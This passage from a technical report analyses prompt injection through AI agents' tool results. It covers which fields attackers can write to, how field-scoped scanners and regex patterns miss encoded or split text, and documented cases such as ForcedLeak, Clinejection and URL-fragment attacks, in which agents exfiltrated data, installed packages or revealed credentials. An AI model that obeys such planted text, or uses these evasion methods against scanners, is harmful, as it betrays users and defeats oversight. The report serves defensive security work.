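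If these results hold in practice, the case for skipping fields depends a good deal on the classifier. If a team's classifier already handles structured data well, skipping fields would remove few false alarms and still lose coverage. However, Liu's paper is a single-author preprint based on simulated data, and real exports from an HR system are probably messier. Its attacks were also fixed in advance, so detection rates would be lower against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

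Field scoping does not reduce false alarms in the fields the scanner still reads. The complete defence in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) had a 5.7% false positive rate on harmless retrieved text. Most false positives came from text that resembled instructions, such as technical documentation describing system commands. In a tool result, that text would normally be in a body or description field, which even a narrow key list includes.

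### How many tasks an agent loses

A false alarm matters when it stops the agent from finishing its work, and several groups have measured this in tests without attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding AgentDojo's own detector to GPT-4o cut the share of the benchmark's tasks it completed from 83.0% to 41.5%. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller but still large losses with newer models.

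*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent has to follow some instructions it finds in tool results, such as a request to log in before checkout. Several of these researchers had also worked on PIGuard, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

| Benchmark and model | No detector | ProtectAI v2 | PIGuard | Prompt Guard 2 | Source |
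|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Claude 4 Sonnet | 89.4% | 55.7% | 62.9% | – | Kim and colleagues |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% | 58.8% | 65.0% | – | Kim and colleagues |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 60.0% | Li and colleagues |
| AgentDyn, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 1.7% | 11.7% | 56.7% | Li and colleagues |

The losses on AgentDojo are serious but smaller than Liu's count of affected tasks would suggest. ProtectAI's classifier flagged at least one result in 69.1% of tasks, yet Claude 4 Sonnet still completed 55.7% of them. Liu treats every flagged task as blocked, but in the password example the tool had already changed the password before the detector scanned the confirmation. An agent can often continue without a confirmation message, but not without the contents of a file it was asked to summarise.

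With the ProtectAI classifier, agents completed almost no tasks on AgentDyn. Li and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's limited ability to tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. Prompt Guard 2 changed the completion rate by only a few points in either direction, which amounts to a handful of tasks. It also stopped fewer attacks than the ProtectAI classifier. With GPT-4o, 27.2% of attacks succeeded under Prompt Guard 2, against 37.8% with no defence.

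None of these groups tested a field-limited scanner, so we don't know how many of the lost tasks scoping would have saved. Scoping would probably help less on AgentDyn than on StackOne's payloads, because helpful instructions tend to be in web pages and e-mails, which a scoped scanner still has to read.

### Computing time

On the same 940 payloads, Dingeto reports that the extractor reduced the mean time per payload from about 83 to 45 milliseconds, including the time the extractor itself takes. This is again the vendor's own measurement. A simple model helps to show when other teams could expect a similar saving:

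T = a + b × u

Here T is the time to scan one result, a is a fixed time per result, u is the number of pieces of text the classifier scores, and b is the time per piece. In Defender, a piece is one chunk, and every string needs at least one, so a UUID takes a chunk, just as a short sentence does.

StackOne doesn't publish a or b, but suppose a is 3 milliseconds and b is 2 milliseconds. Scanning a result with 40 short strings then takes 83 milliseconds. Scanning only 22 of them takes 47 milliseconds, close to what StackOne measured. Skipping fields saves this much on business records because so many of their fields are short identifiers and dates.

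For a result with two identifiers and one long report that fills 38 chunks, the scan again takes 83 milliseconds. Dropping both identifiers removes two thirds of the fields but only reduces the time to 79 milliseconds. The saving depends on how much text the scanner skips, so scoping hardly helps with long e-mails, documents or web pages. If the result is a single string, the extractor has nothing to remove and only adds its own running time.

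Reading fewer fields doesn't shorten the time it takes to load the classifier, which StackOne puts at one to two seconds on the first call. A developer can avoid that delay by loading the classifier at startup. Pattern matching takes about one millisecond in total, so skipping fields there saves almost no time.

Batching also saves time, without reducing coverage. Running the classifier separately on each of a thousand fields would be slow, mostly because of the overhead of each run, so Defender scores chunks from many fields together. Even with batching and the extractor on, the mean time per tool result is above the original design goal, which Dingeto gives as under 30 milliseconds. The shorter times StackOne advertises, such as the roughly 10 milliseconds in its README, apply to short samples of text.

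Users care about how long the whole task takes. Kim and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with three models and no attacks. ProtectAI's classifier made runs 4% to 16% longer, and PIGuard made them 6% to 22% longer. Halving that overhead would shorten a run by between 2% and 9%. That saving is useful, but avoiding false alarms is a stronger reason to skip fields.

Dingeto estimates that checking a tool result with a large language model takes 100 to 300 milliseconds, or two to six seconds for an inbox of 20 e-mails. In tests by Kim and colleagues, PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections, made runs take about 1.8 to 2.4 times as long. Providers usually charge by the amount of text, so sending fewer fields would reduce the bill. The delay would shrink less, because the scanner still has to make a call for every result with any text left to check.

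## Which fields can an attacker write to?

A scanner can safely skip a field if the attacker has no way to put text in it. A field's name is a poor guide to whether an attacker can write to it. In our pull request, `labels[].name` looks like text and Defender's pattern matching scans it, but a stranger who proposes a change normally can't set it. The stranger can choose the branch name, `head.ref`, which pattern matching skips.

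A field is reachable for an attacker who can set all or part of its value. Its capacity is how much text of the attacker's choosing it can hold, which depends on its type, length limit and allowed characters. A reachable field can have almost no capacity. For example, whoever opens a pull request can set its `draft` field, but only to true or false.

### Tracing a value to its writer

A developer can work through a tool's fields in three steps:

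1. Name the attacker. Four types cover most systems: an outsider, who can send an e-mail or fill in a public form; an ordinary account holder, such as a customer logged in to a help desk; an insider, such as an employee or a project's maintainer; and whoever runs the tool server.
2. For each field, find out who or what sets the value, and whether the attacker could be that person or influence that process.
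3. For each reachable field, write down the maximum length, the allowed characters, and any changes the server makes before returning the value, such as cutting it short or encoding its spaces.

Which fields an attacker can write to depends on who the attacker is, and being more trusted doesn't always let an attacker write to more fields. A maintainer of the project in our example could create a label with any wording and edit the title, but couldn't change the login of the person who opened the pull request. Someone who only comments on the pull request can't write to any of the 14 fields, because this result doesn't include comments.

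Step 2 is easy to get wrong when the data names its own author. Git, the software that records the commits, stores whatever author name and email address the committer typed into its settings, so a stranger can make a commit appear to come from a maintainer. *Malicious Pull Requests* (2026), a survey of attacks on GitHub projects by the security vendor SafeDep, therefore counts the names and addresses on unsigned commits among the things an outsider controls. The login of the account that opened the pull request is better evidence, since GitHub makes people sign in.

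Services also copy values from one field to another, often without documenting it. A developer can find these copies by entering a distinctive, harmless word through the same input an attacker would use, then searching the whole result for it, including the keys.

Step 3 depends on where the system enforces a limit. If a web page stops accepting text after 80 characters but the server doesn't check the length, an attacker can exceed the limit by sending text directly to the server. When the documentation gives no limit, the developer has to test for one.

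### Four kinds of value

The system generates some values itself. In GitHub's sample data for a pull request, these include the numeric `id`, the pull request's number, and the `node_id`. An outsider causes GitHub to create these values but can't choose what they contain. A classifier that reads every string would still score `node_id`, because it is a string.

It is less clear whether an attacker can write to the commit hash, a long code that identifies a commit. Lobacevski (2021), in *Keeping your GitHub Actions and workflows secure Part 2*, lists it among the values that an outsider is unlikely to control or use for an attack, but SafeDep lists the hash of a pull request's latest commit as attacker-controlled. The two sources probably define control differently. An attacker decides which commit the hash identifies, but Git calculates the characters from the commit's contents. The attacker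 could fix a few characters by trying many slightly different commits, but a few digits and letters from a to f are not enough to write an instruction.

Users choose other values under constraints. Logins, branch names, file names and e-mail addresses belong here, and their constraints vary a lot:

- GitHub logins are short and contain only letters, digits and hyphens.
- Branch names can't contain spaces or colons, according to Lobacevski, but they allow quotation marks, semicolons and many other symbols.
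- E-mail addresses are much more flexible than most people expect. Lobacevski points out that the standards allow such odd addresses that many sign-up forms wrongly reject valid ones.
- File names can contain spaces. In a test on a Microsoft project, Synacktiv's *GitHub Actions exploitation* used a file whose name also contained brackets, quotation marks and semicolons.

These rules exist to keep software working and do little to stop someone from writing words. A branch name without spaces can still be a readable phrase, such as `fix-invoice-rounding`.

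Free text, such as the title, the body and the commit messages, has the fewest constraints.

Finally, the system derives some values from users' choices. In our example, `head.repo.html_url` contains the user's login and the name of the fork, the user's copy of the project. One choice can end up in many such fields. A sample response in GitHub's documentation repeats a reviewer's login in at least six web addresses, including those for the reviewer's followers and starred projects. GitHub's `head.label` field joins the login and the branch name with a colon, as in `Ada0910:version2.0`, from a pull request record on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models.

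Derived fields can also look as if the tool's developer wrote them. Arcjet, a security company, has an MCP server that agents use to look up requests made to a customer's website. Arcjet's *How we defend MCP tool outputs from prompt injection* gives the example of a `summary` field that reports why Arcjet denied a request. An easy way to write the summary is with a template that inserts the requested path and the name and value of a header sent with the request. Anyone able to send the website a request could then supply part of the text, even though Arcjet wrote the rest. Arcjet avoids this by keeping such values in a separate part of the result.

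Developers can be wrong about whether an attacker can control a value. Arcjet's tests plant hostile text in rule IDs and bot categories, as well as in paths and headers, and check that none of it turns up in the fields that are supposed to be safe. This is a sensible precaution because some systems may use a name that a customer typed as an "ID".

### GitHub's list of untrusted values

GitHub published a list of fields that outsiders can write to, but its purpose was to prevent shell command injection rather than prompt injection. The list is for users of GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as testing the code in a new pull request. Each job can use data about the event that started it, and careless developers paste some of that data straight into a shell command. An attacker who writes a command in the right field can run it on the machine that does the job.

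Synacktiv reproduces GitHub's list of 17 fields that developers should not trust. Eight are prose: the titles and bodies of issues and pull requests, the bodies of comments and reviews, and commit messages in two places. The other nine are the names and e-mail addresses of commit authors, the names of wiki pages, and branch names in several forms. Scanning only the prose fields would therefore miss about half of the list.

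GitHub's *Script injections* lists ten typical endings for the names of untrusted values: `body`, `default_branch`, `email`, `head_ref`, `label`, `message`, `name`, `page_name`, `ref` and `title`. Only four (`body`, `message`, `name` and `title`) are on the key list that StackOne gives for `github_*` tools. The `label` ending seems to refer to `head.label`, which joins the login and branch name, rather than to the labels that maintainers put on a pull request.

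Matching fields by the ending of their names is convenient, but like any list of key names, it can also match fields whose text an outsider can't write. `labels[].name` ends in `name`, but an outsider can't write it. `base.ref`, the name of the branch that would receive the changes, ends in `ref`. The person opening the pull request picks that branch from those already in the project, so they can't choose the wording.

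The list was also made for shell commands, and some fields matter for shell injection but not prompt injection, or vice versa. It leaves out the login, presumably because a login can contain only letters, digits and hyphens, which aren't enough to break into a shell command. Those characters can still spell words that a language model reads, so the restriction offers less protection against prompt injection. The list also leaves out file names, but SafeDep's table of what an outsider controls includes the paths of changed files, along with the title, body, branch name, commit messages and comments.

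Attackers use less obvious fields, such as branch names and file names. SafeDep reports that in early 2026 automated attackers put shell commands in both while making only trivial changes to the code. NVD's *CVE-2023-49291* (2023), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes an add-on for GitHub Actions that an attacker could exploit with a specially crafted branch name. Both cases are evidence that outsiders can write to these fields, but they don't show that an AI agent would obey text placed there.

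### The pull request, field by field

Suppose the attacker is an outsider who opens the pull request from a fork. They control everything in the fork, including its branches, files and commits, but have no rights in the original project. The table shows which of the 14 fields this attacker can write to under GitHub's rules, and whether Defender's pattern matching reads each one, assuming the tool's name begins with `github_`.

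| Field | Kind of value | What the outsider can put there | Read by Defender's patterns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `title` | Free text | Text | Yes |
| `body` | Free text | Text | Yes |
| `commits[].message` | Free text | Text | Yes |
| `user.login` | Constrained choice | A short name | No |
| `head.ref` | Constrained choice | Text without spaces or colons | No |
| `diffstat` | Constrained choice (keys), derived (values) | File paths, in the keys | No |
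| `head.repo.html_url` | Derived | A login and the fork's name, inside an address | No |
| `labels[].name` | Constrained choice, made by maintainers | Nothing | Yes |
| `avatar` | User's choice | A picture | No |
| `state` | Constrained choice | Only a fixed value such as `open` or `closed` | No |
| `draft` | Constrained choice | Only true or false | No |
| `additions` | Derived | Only a number | No |
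| `created_at` | Generated by the system | Nothing, apart from choosing the moment | No |
| `id` | Generated by the system | Nothing | No |

The outsider can put text in seven of the 14 fields. Pattern matching reads three of those seven, so its coverage against this attacker is 3 out of 7, or 43%. The classifier raises this to 6 out of 7 if it reads every string, missing only the file paths in `diffstat`. With the extractor in front of the classifier, coverage is between 3 and 6 out of 7.

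The number of fields a scanner reads is therefore a poor measure of its coverage. Pattern matching reads four fields, but one of them, `labels[].name`, doesn't count towards coverage here. Reading it could still cause a false alarm, for example if a maintainer has named a label "ignore".

An outsider can't set labels, because that requires rights in the project. Some projects rely on this. GitHub's documentation for CodeQL, its tool for finding security flaws, discusses jobs that run a stranger's code only after a pull request has the label "safe to test". But if a bot adds labels according to which files have changed, an outsider can influence which labels appear, though the maintainers still choose the wording.

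An attacker can also set the avatar, since users choose their own pictures. The seven fields exclude it because the attacker supplies an image instead of text, though an image can show words.

A team could decide what to trust by author instead of by field. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a system that ranks content by its author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it, regardless of the field's name. Content from owners, members and collaborators counts as "approved", and content from other contributors is normally "unapproved". Merged pull requests, which a maintainer has accepted into the project, rank highest.

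This ranking fits the procedure above well, but it applies to whole objects, such as pull requests and comments, and one object can have several writers. In our pull request, an outsider wrote the title and maintainers added the labels. After the merge, the title, branch name and commit messages are still the outsider's words. A maintainer who checked the code carefully may never have looked at the branch name.

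Approval can also go out of date. The CodeQL documentation warns that an attacker may change the code after a maintainer has reviewed it and added the label. The same could happen with a description that its author can still edit. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the system will keep treating that account's comments as approved. A team worried about stolen accounts should therefore redo the table with an insider as the attacker.

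### Length limits on a Salesforce form

An outsider needs an account to write on GitHub, but an attack that the security company Noma Security found in 2025 required only a public web form. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a repost of Noma's report on a security forum, describes the attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents. The form, called Web-to-Lead, lets visitors to a company's website leave their details, which Salesforce stores in the company's customer database as a "lead", or possible customer. When an employee later asks the agent about the lead, the agent reads what the visitor wrote.

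Noma compared five of the form's fields to find the best place for an injection. The word counts below assume about six characters per English word, including the space.

| Field | Limit in characters | Roughly, in words | Noma's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 40 | 7 | Too limited |
| Last name | 80 | 13 | Too limited |
| Company | 40 | 7 | Too limited |
| Email | 80 | 13 | Too limited |
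| Description | 42,000 | 7,000 | Optimal |

An attacker can write to all five fields equally easily, and the fields differ only in how much text they hold. Noma put its instructions in the description. The instructions made the agent collect other leads' email addresses and send them out in an image URL on an expired domain that Noma had bought for $5. Salesforce trusted the domain because it was still on a list of approved sites.

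Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, reports that Salesforce started enforcing a list of trusted web addresses on 8 September 2025, about six weeks after Noma reported the problem. The list limits where an agent can send data, but an outsider can still write to the description field.

The "too limited" ratings need some care because Noma's report describes no attempt to use the four short fields. Noma had no reason to try them when the description had room for 7,000 words. The text that worked was about 400 characters long, less than 1% of what the description allows. The four short fields hold 240 characters in total, so that exact text wouldn't have fitted. But part of it was a test question about mixing colours, which a real attacker could leave out.

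An attacker could also spread an instruction over several fields, a technique that GitHub Next mentions as a way around content filters. Anyone can submit the form more than once, so if the agent reads a list of leads, the attacker's total space is the space in one lead multiplied by the number of fake leads on the list. A developer who checks each field separately and concludes that 80 characters are harmless would miss this. Noma's test doesn't show whether a model would put the pieces together.

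Noma also doesn't say whether Salesforce enforces these limits when someone submits data without using the form. If only the web page enforces them, the short fields may hold more text than the table shows.

Noma used the `description` field, which a key list designed for prose would have covered. StackOne's list for `crm_*` tools includes `description` but not `company` or `email`. Pattern matching may still not have recognised the instructions, because they were phrased as a customer's questions. By default, the hosted version of Defender also skips scanning above 10,000 words, a limit that two leads with full descriptions would exceed.

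### When the attacker runs the tool server

So far we have assumed that the tool server faithfully reports what other people have written. An attacker who runs the server, or has broken into it, can write to every field. They can put a paragraph in `created_at`, replace the number in `id` with a string, or add an undocumented field. JSON doesn't prevent any of this. The agent's software can reject a string where it expects a number, but checking the type won't catch a long string in a field meant for a short one.

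GitHub's *Security Architecture*, which describes the company's system for running AI agents on projects, treats MCP servers as untrusted. It also assumes that an attacker may compromise components such as containers, the isolated environments in which programs run. A compromised component may do anything its permissions allow.

The server's developer does not have to be malicious. Most software uses packages written by other people, and SafeDep reports that in May 2026 attackers compromised more than 400 popular packages through malicious pull requests. A server that installed a compromised package could start returning the attacker's text without any change to its name or owner.

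When an attacker controls the server, a key list fails easily, because the attacker can see which keys it leaves out and put the injection under one of them. Defender's extractor should do better, because a sentence under `created_at` doesn't look like a timestamp. Cleaning inside the server, as in Zscaler's product, offers no protection if the attacker can switch it off.

Choosing fields by tool name is also risky because in MCP the server names its own tools. A hostile server could name its tool `gmail_search`. If the agent's software passes that name to Defender, pattern matching would read only the four keys on the e-mail list and miss any instructions the server put under `description`.

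## What can be hidden in identifiers, URLs and other unscanned text?

The outsider who opens our pull request can put text in four fields that Defender's pattern matching skips: the login, the branch name, the web address and the file paths in `diffstat`. An attacker can do harm through fields like these in three ways:

- A planted instruction is text that the model reads and follows.
- A pointer is an address, path or record number that leads the agent to something the attacker controls, so that the harmful text arrives in a later tool result.
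- A false value is well-formed but wrong data, such as another person's e-mail address or account number.

Scanning more fields helps mainly against planted instructions. A pointer or a false value may contain no suspicious wording, so an injection scanner could check it and correctly let it through.

### Pointers

Suppose an agent reads our pull request and then opens `head.repo.html_url` to see the rest of the code. The address is genuine, but the outsider owns the repository and can put instructions in any file there. The scanner can still find them if the file comes back as a tool result, but not if the content arrives by a route the scanner doesn't cover, such as the hosted web search that Pydantic's component can't check.

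A branch name can also point to injected text stored elsewhere. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes an automated attacker that opened two pull requests in late February 2026 on ambient-code/platform, where an AI agent reviewed incoming code. One branch name consisted of two emoji, a robot and a lobster, so a scan of the name would find no instructions. The project's review job used the branch name to fetch the attacker's copy of the project, which included a rewritten `CLAUDE.md`, a file that the agent reads for project instructions. The rewritten file contained instructions to change the README, push the change and post a comment approving the pull request.

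The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused both times and posted a warning. The job allowed it only a few commands for reading and commenting, so it couldn't have pushed the change anyway.

In some attacks, the harmful part may never appear in a tool result. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports a June 2026 demonstration by 0DIN, a Mozilla security team. Routine setup steps in a clean-looking repository led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fetch and run a program stored in DNS, the system that translates website names into numeric addresses. The program gave the attacker remote control of the developer's machine. When one command downloads and runs a program, a scanner of tool results may receive only what the command prints.

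Some scanners check a link's domain. Lakera, a security vendor, documents a detector that flags any URL whose domain is not among the million most popular, unless the developer has allowed it. This should catch most newly registered domains. It would miss a hostile repository on GitHub, because GitHub's domain is popular, and it would flag many small businesses' websites.

### False values

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice, and an attacker has replaced the supplier's account number with their own. The agent looks up the number and sends the money to the attacker, though it received no instructions except the user's. The check digits in an international account number don't help, because they catch typing errors and the attacker's account is real.

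OpenAI gives the example of a customer who says that a refund never arrived. The claim reads the same whether it is true or false, and a scanner doesn't have the payment records needed to check it. OpenAI suggests giving agents limits like those companies already place on human support staff, such as a cap on refunds.

Documented cases of false values misleading an agent are harder to find than cases of planted instructions, but false values also mislead ordinary software. NVD's *CVE-2026-22665* (2026) describes a flaw in prompts.chat, a website for sharing prompts, which handled capitalization in usernames inconsistently. An attacker could impersonate a user by using a name that differed only in its capitals. An agent that decides whom to trust by `user.login` could be fooled in the same way, and neither name would contain anything for an injection scanner to flag.

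### What each field can hold

A planted instruction needs enough room and some way to separate the words. The table gives typical limits, though individual services often set lower ones. The last column assumes that the scanner reads the field and searches for a phrase with ordinary spaces between the words.

| Where the text sits | Typical room | Spaces | Would a phrase rule match? |
|---|---|---|---|
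| URL path | Thousands of characters for the whole URL | Encoded as `%20` | Only after decoding |
| URL query | As above | Encoded as `%20` or `+` | Only after decoding |
| URL fragment | As above | Encoded as `%20` | Only after decoding |
| File name | About 255 characters, or 40 words | Allowed | Yes, unless the attacker joins the words |
| Branch name | Long enough for a sentence | Not allowed | No |
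| GitHub login | 39 characters, or six words | Not allowed | No |
| Display name | Varies widely | Allowed | Yes |
| Identifier chosen by a user or sender | Varies widely | Often allowed | Yes, if it contains spaces |
| Request header copied into a log | Often thousands of characters | Allowed | Yes |
| Key in a JSON object | No limit in JSON itself | Allowed | Yes, if the scanner reads keys |

Of the fields that scanners commonly skip, URLs have the most room for hidden text. In `https://shop.example/invoices/48213?view=full#totals`, the path is `/invoices/48213`, the query is `view=full` and the fragment is `totals`. The path usually has to match a real page, but many sites ignore query parameters they don't recognise, so an attacker can add text there without breaking the link. Anyone can add a fragment to a link to any site, because the browser uses it to jump to part of the page and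 doesn't send it to the website. In *HashJack*, Simonovich (2025) used fragments to attack three browser assistants.

Percent-encoding reduces how much text fits in a URL. With `%20` in place of each space, an average English word needs about eight characters instead of six, so a URL of 2,000 characters holds roughly 250 words. Text in other alphabets takes more room, and a Cyrillic letter, for example, becomes six characters.

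In the campaign Sharma describes, the attacker used a branch name of 11 hyphenated words that looked like a bug fix description. The attacker also hid shell commands in file names as Base64 text. A shell command can include its own decoding step, but a language model would have to decode the text itself.

A login holds much less text, but it can still reach the model. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) reproduces the prompt of an agent that sorted new issues (bug reports and requests) for Cline, an open-source coding tool. The prompt included the login of the issue's author as well as the issue's title. A login of six hyphenated words is too short for most instructions, but it may be enough to support an instruction in another field.

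Display names are usually longer and allow spaces. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, which Security Boulevard republished in June 2026, reports a successful attack on OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can message like a contact. The attacker sent the victim a contact card with an instruction after the person's name, and the victim forwarded the card to the agent. The screen cut the name short, so the victim saw nothing odd. A contact card can also hold a phone number, an address and work details, but OpenClaw always passed on only the name. Defender's key list for e-mail tools would skip the name field.

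Many identifiers can contain any text. The sender's software writes the Message-ID of an e-mail, and the unique ID of a calendar invitation can be any string. Order references, product codes and the IDs that one system stores for records in another are often free text too. Defender's default key list would normally skip all of these. The extractor would probably keep a sentence under `id` if it had spaces, but might drop it if the words were joined with hyphens.

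Log entries often include parts of a web request, such as the path and the User-Agent header, which browsers use to identify themselves. The sender can write anything in that header, including spaces, so an injection there needs no encoding. Ordinary patterns could match it, but only if the scanner reads the key that holds it. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes an injection placed in this header.

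JSON keys can hold whole sentences, because any string is a valid key. Even a key that looks like a normal programming name can influence a model. HiddenLayer's *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters* reports that certain parameter names in a tool were enough to extract sensitive data, including the agent's full system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

### Why patterns miss joined and encoded words

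The next table shows two regular expressions applied to one harmless phrase. The first, `the\s+total`, matches two words separated by white space, and the second, `\btotal\b`, matches one whole word.

| Form of the phrase | Where it might occur | `the\s+total` | `\btotal\b` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `round the total once` | Body, display name, header | Match | Match |
| `round-the-total-once` | Branch name, URL path | No match | Match |
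| `round+the+total+once` | URL query | No match | Match |
| `round%20the%20total%20once` | Any part of a URL after the domain | No match | No match |
| `round_the_total_once` | Key, file name | No match | No match |
| `roundTheTotalOnce` | Key | No match | No match |

The phrase rule works only on the first form. The single-word rule does better, but it misses words that touch a digit or underscore. It uses `\b` to find the edge of a word, and regular expressions count digits and underscores as parts of words. In `%20total`, for example, the rule finds no edge between the `0` and the `t`. A developer who adds URLs to a key list without changing the patterns may therefore gain very little.

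The scanner could first decode the URL, replace hyphens and underscores with spaces, and split camelCase names into words. This would restore most matches, but it would also turn many harmless names into short commands. Defender's classifier once flagged `restrictAbsenceEdit`, which looks even more like a command when split into "restrict absence edit".

A classifier may still recognise joined words, depending largely on whether its training data included any.

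### Text split across fields

A scanner may judge fields one at a time, but the model reads them together. Suppose the scanner flags any text that scores at least 0.5. An attacker splits an instruction into two parts, A and B, which score 0.2 and 0.3, so both pass. If the scanner had scored A and B as one text, the result might have been 0.9. (These scores are invented.)

An attacker can spread an instruction across several fields without splitting a sentence. One field might say that the usual steps are listed under a certain heading, a second might list the steps, and a third might hold only an address. Each field looks like ordinary office text, and they form an instruction only when combined.

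Skipping some fields makes it easier to split an injection across fields. The attacker can put the most suspicious part in a skipped field and use a scanned field only to refer to it. Commit messages often refer to details elsewhere, so the scanner is unlikely to flag one that does. Even a short login could complete text begun in the title, and in Cline's prompt the title and login were on consecutive lines.

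Scanning the whole result as one text would help with sentences split in two. However, small classifiers can read only a limited amount of text at once, so parts at opposite ends of a long result may never be scored together. The parts can also arrive in different results, such as two e-mails that the agent opens one after the other, and a scanner that treats each result separately can't combine them.

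How often this works in practice is uncertain. The model has to put the parts together despite the keys and punctuation between them, and each extra part adds another point where the attack can fail. The attacks in the next table didn't need to split their text, because each had enough room in one place.

### Documented attacks

The table lists five cases, and its last column shows whether Defender's default key list would cover the field. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) and Kosman's *Poison everywhere* (2025) both tested coding tools. The five reports show that models will act on text in these places, most of which a key list would skip, but none describes an attack that got past a scanner limited to certain fields.

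| Where the text sat | System | Fix | On the key list? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL fragment | Comet, Copilot for Edge, Gemini for Chrome | Perplexity and Microsoft fixed it in October and November 2025; Google declined | No | Simonovich |
| User-Agent header in a log | Gemini Cloud Assist | Google stopped displaying clickable links in log summaries by March 2025 | No, under a key such as `userAgent` | Tenable |
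| File name | Windsurf 1.10.7 | Windsurf pointed to an existing warning about untrusted folders (2025) | No | Tenable |
| Parameter name and added key in a tool definition | Cursor | No fix described (May 2025) | No | Kosman |
| Issue title | Cline's issue-sorting agent | Cline removed the agent on 9 February 2026 | Yes | adnanthekhan |

All five cases involved models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well be harder to mislead.

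The URL fragments had the widest range of effects. On demonstration websites, Simonovich got all three assistants to show false information, such as invented stock news or a changed medicine dose, while the user was on a page the attacker had not altered. Comet, Perplexity's browser, could also act on its own. When the user asked about a loan, it sent account details and contact information to the attacker's address in the background. Edge asked for confirmation before opening a planted link, and Chrome often turned such links into Google searches. The same prompts failed on Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's browser, Atlas.

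Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells protection against attacks like this, but Microsoft and Perplexity both confirmed the problem by fixing it. Google classified the behaviour as intended. In all three browsers, the software gave the page's URL to the model directly, so a scanner that checks only tool results would not have checked it. The case is still good evidence that a URL can carry an instruction, even though it looks like technical data.

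The log attack is the closest of the five to our subject because the assistant looked up structured records and read a header that an outsider had written. The attacker only had to send a web request to a site that kept logs. If an employee later asked Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's helper for its cloud service, which function had run most recently, the assistant would read the log entry and could show the employee a phishing link. The planted text was hidden unless the employee opened the additional details. A video in Tenable's *The Trifecta* shows the attack through to the phishing step. Google's fix makes the link harder to click, but an outsider can still write to the header.

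Prompt injection through file names worked against two coding assistants. Windsurf added a file's name to the user's prompt and followed the instruction in it. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a similar attack in which the name entered the prompt through a list of the files in the current folder. Whatever the user typed, even "hello", the assistant would follow the instruction in the file name, run a script and send the contents of a file to an outside address, though some actions needed the user's approval. Escaping the name (marking its special characters so that software treats them as plain text) made no difference, as one would expect, since the words stay readable.

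Our `diffstat` field would show a model the same kind of text, as keys. In both of Tenable's cases, though, the user had opened the folder containing the file. Windsurf's defence was that VS Code, the editor it builds on, first prompts the user to say whether they trust the folder's authors. An agent that reviews strangers' pull requests has no such step.

Kosman looked at tool definitions, the descriptions of available tools that an MCP server sends before any call. Earlier work had concentrated on the `description` field, much as key lists do for tool results. Kosman planted text in four other places and tried each in Cursor:

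1. Text in a parameter's `type` failed, because Cursor rejected the definition as invalid.
2. Text in the list of required parameters partly worked. The model tried to follow it, but Cursor then rejected the call because it included an unknown parameter.
3. Text under an added key called `extra` worked.
4. A parameter name that described the contents of a private file worked, although the rest of the definition was clean.

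The first two results suggest that strict checks on a field's format can stop an attack without a scanner. The last result is weaker evidence about tool results, because a model is supposed to fill in a tool's parameters, which makes a parameter name a kind of request. A key such as a file name in `diffstat` doesn't call for a response, so a model may be less inclined to act on it. Kosman gives no success rates, so we don't know how reliably any of the four worked.

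Kosman's final attack did use tool results. A calculator and a weather service returned what looked like error messages, with instructions to provide the contents of a private file before the tool could continue. The model read the file and sent its contents in the next tool call. Most scanners would check these messages because they arrived as ordinary results. If the tool had raised a real error instead, Pydantic's component would have let the message through without scanning it.

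The Cline case is relevant here because the injected text was short. In adnanthekhan's tests on a copy of the project, a title of about 200 characters led the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, to install a package in every attempt. The title was written to look like a tool error, with a note that the package was needed first. The harmful code was in the package, so the title only had to point to it. A file name or a URL could hold 200 characters, but a login couldn't. The case doesn't involve a skipped field, because `title` is on most key lists. The software also pasted the title straight into the prompt, where a scanner of tool results would not have checked it.

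Cline then suffered a real attack on 17 February 2026, when someone published an unauthorised version of its command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. About 4,000 people downloaded it, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). A week earlier, Cline had tried to revoke its exposed credentials but had deleted the wrong one. adnanthekhan considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm that the attacker used it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) more firmly traces the credential theft to injected issue titles on 27 January.

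SecurityWeek reported in April 2026 that researchers had also used the title of a pull request to make Claude Code Security Review, an agent that checks code for security flaws, run commands and reveal credentials. The agent published the credentials as one of its security findings or left them in the job's log.

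## Is it safe to skip numbers, images and other non-text values?

Defender's classifier reads every string in our pull request but skips `id`, `draft` and `additions`, which are two numbers and a boolean. A scanner probably loses nothing by skipping single values like these. That is less certain for long lists of numbers, and it isn't true for images that the model can see.

### The case for skipping

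*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) builds a defence on this argument. It splits an agent into a quarantined agent, which reads the untrusted content but can't choose any actions, and a privileged agent, which acts without seeing that content. The quarantined agent can pass on four types of value: integers, floating-point numbers, booleans, and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance.

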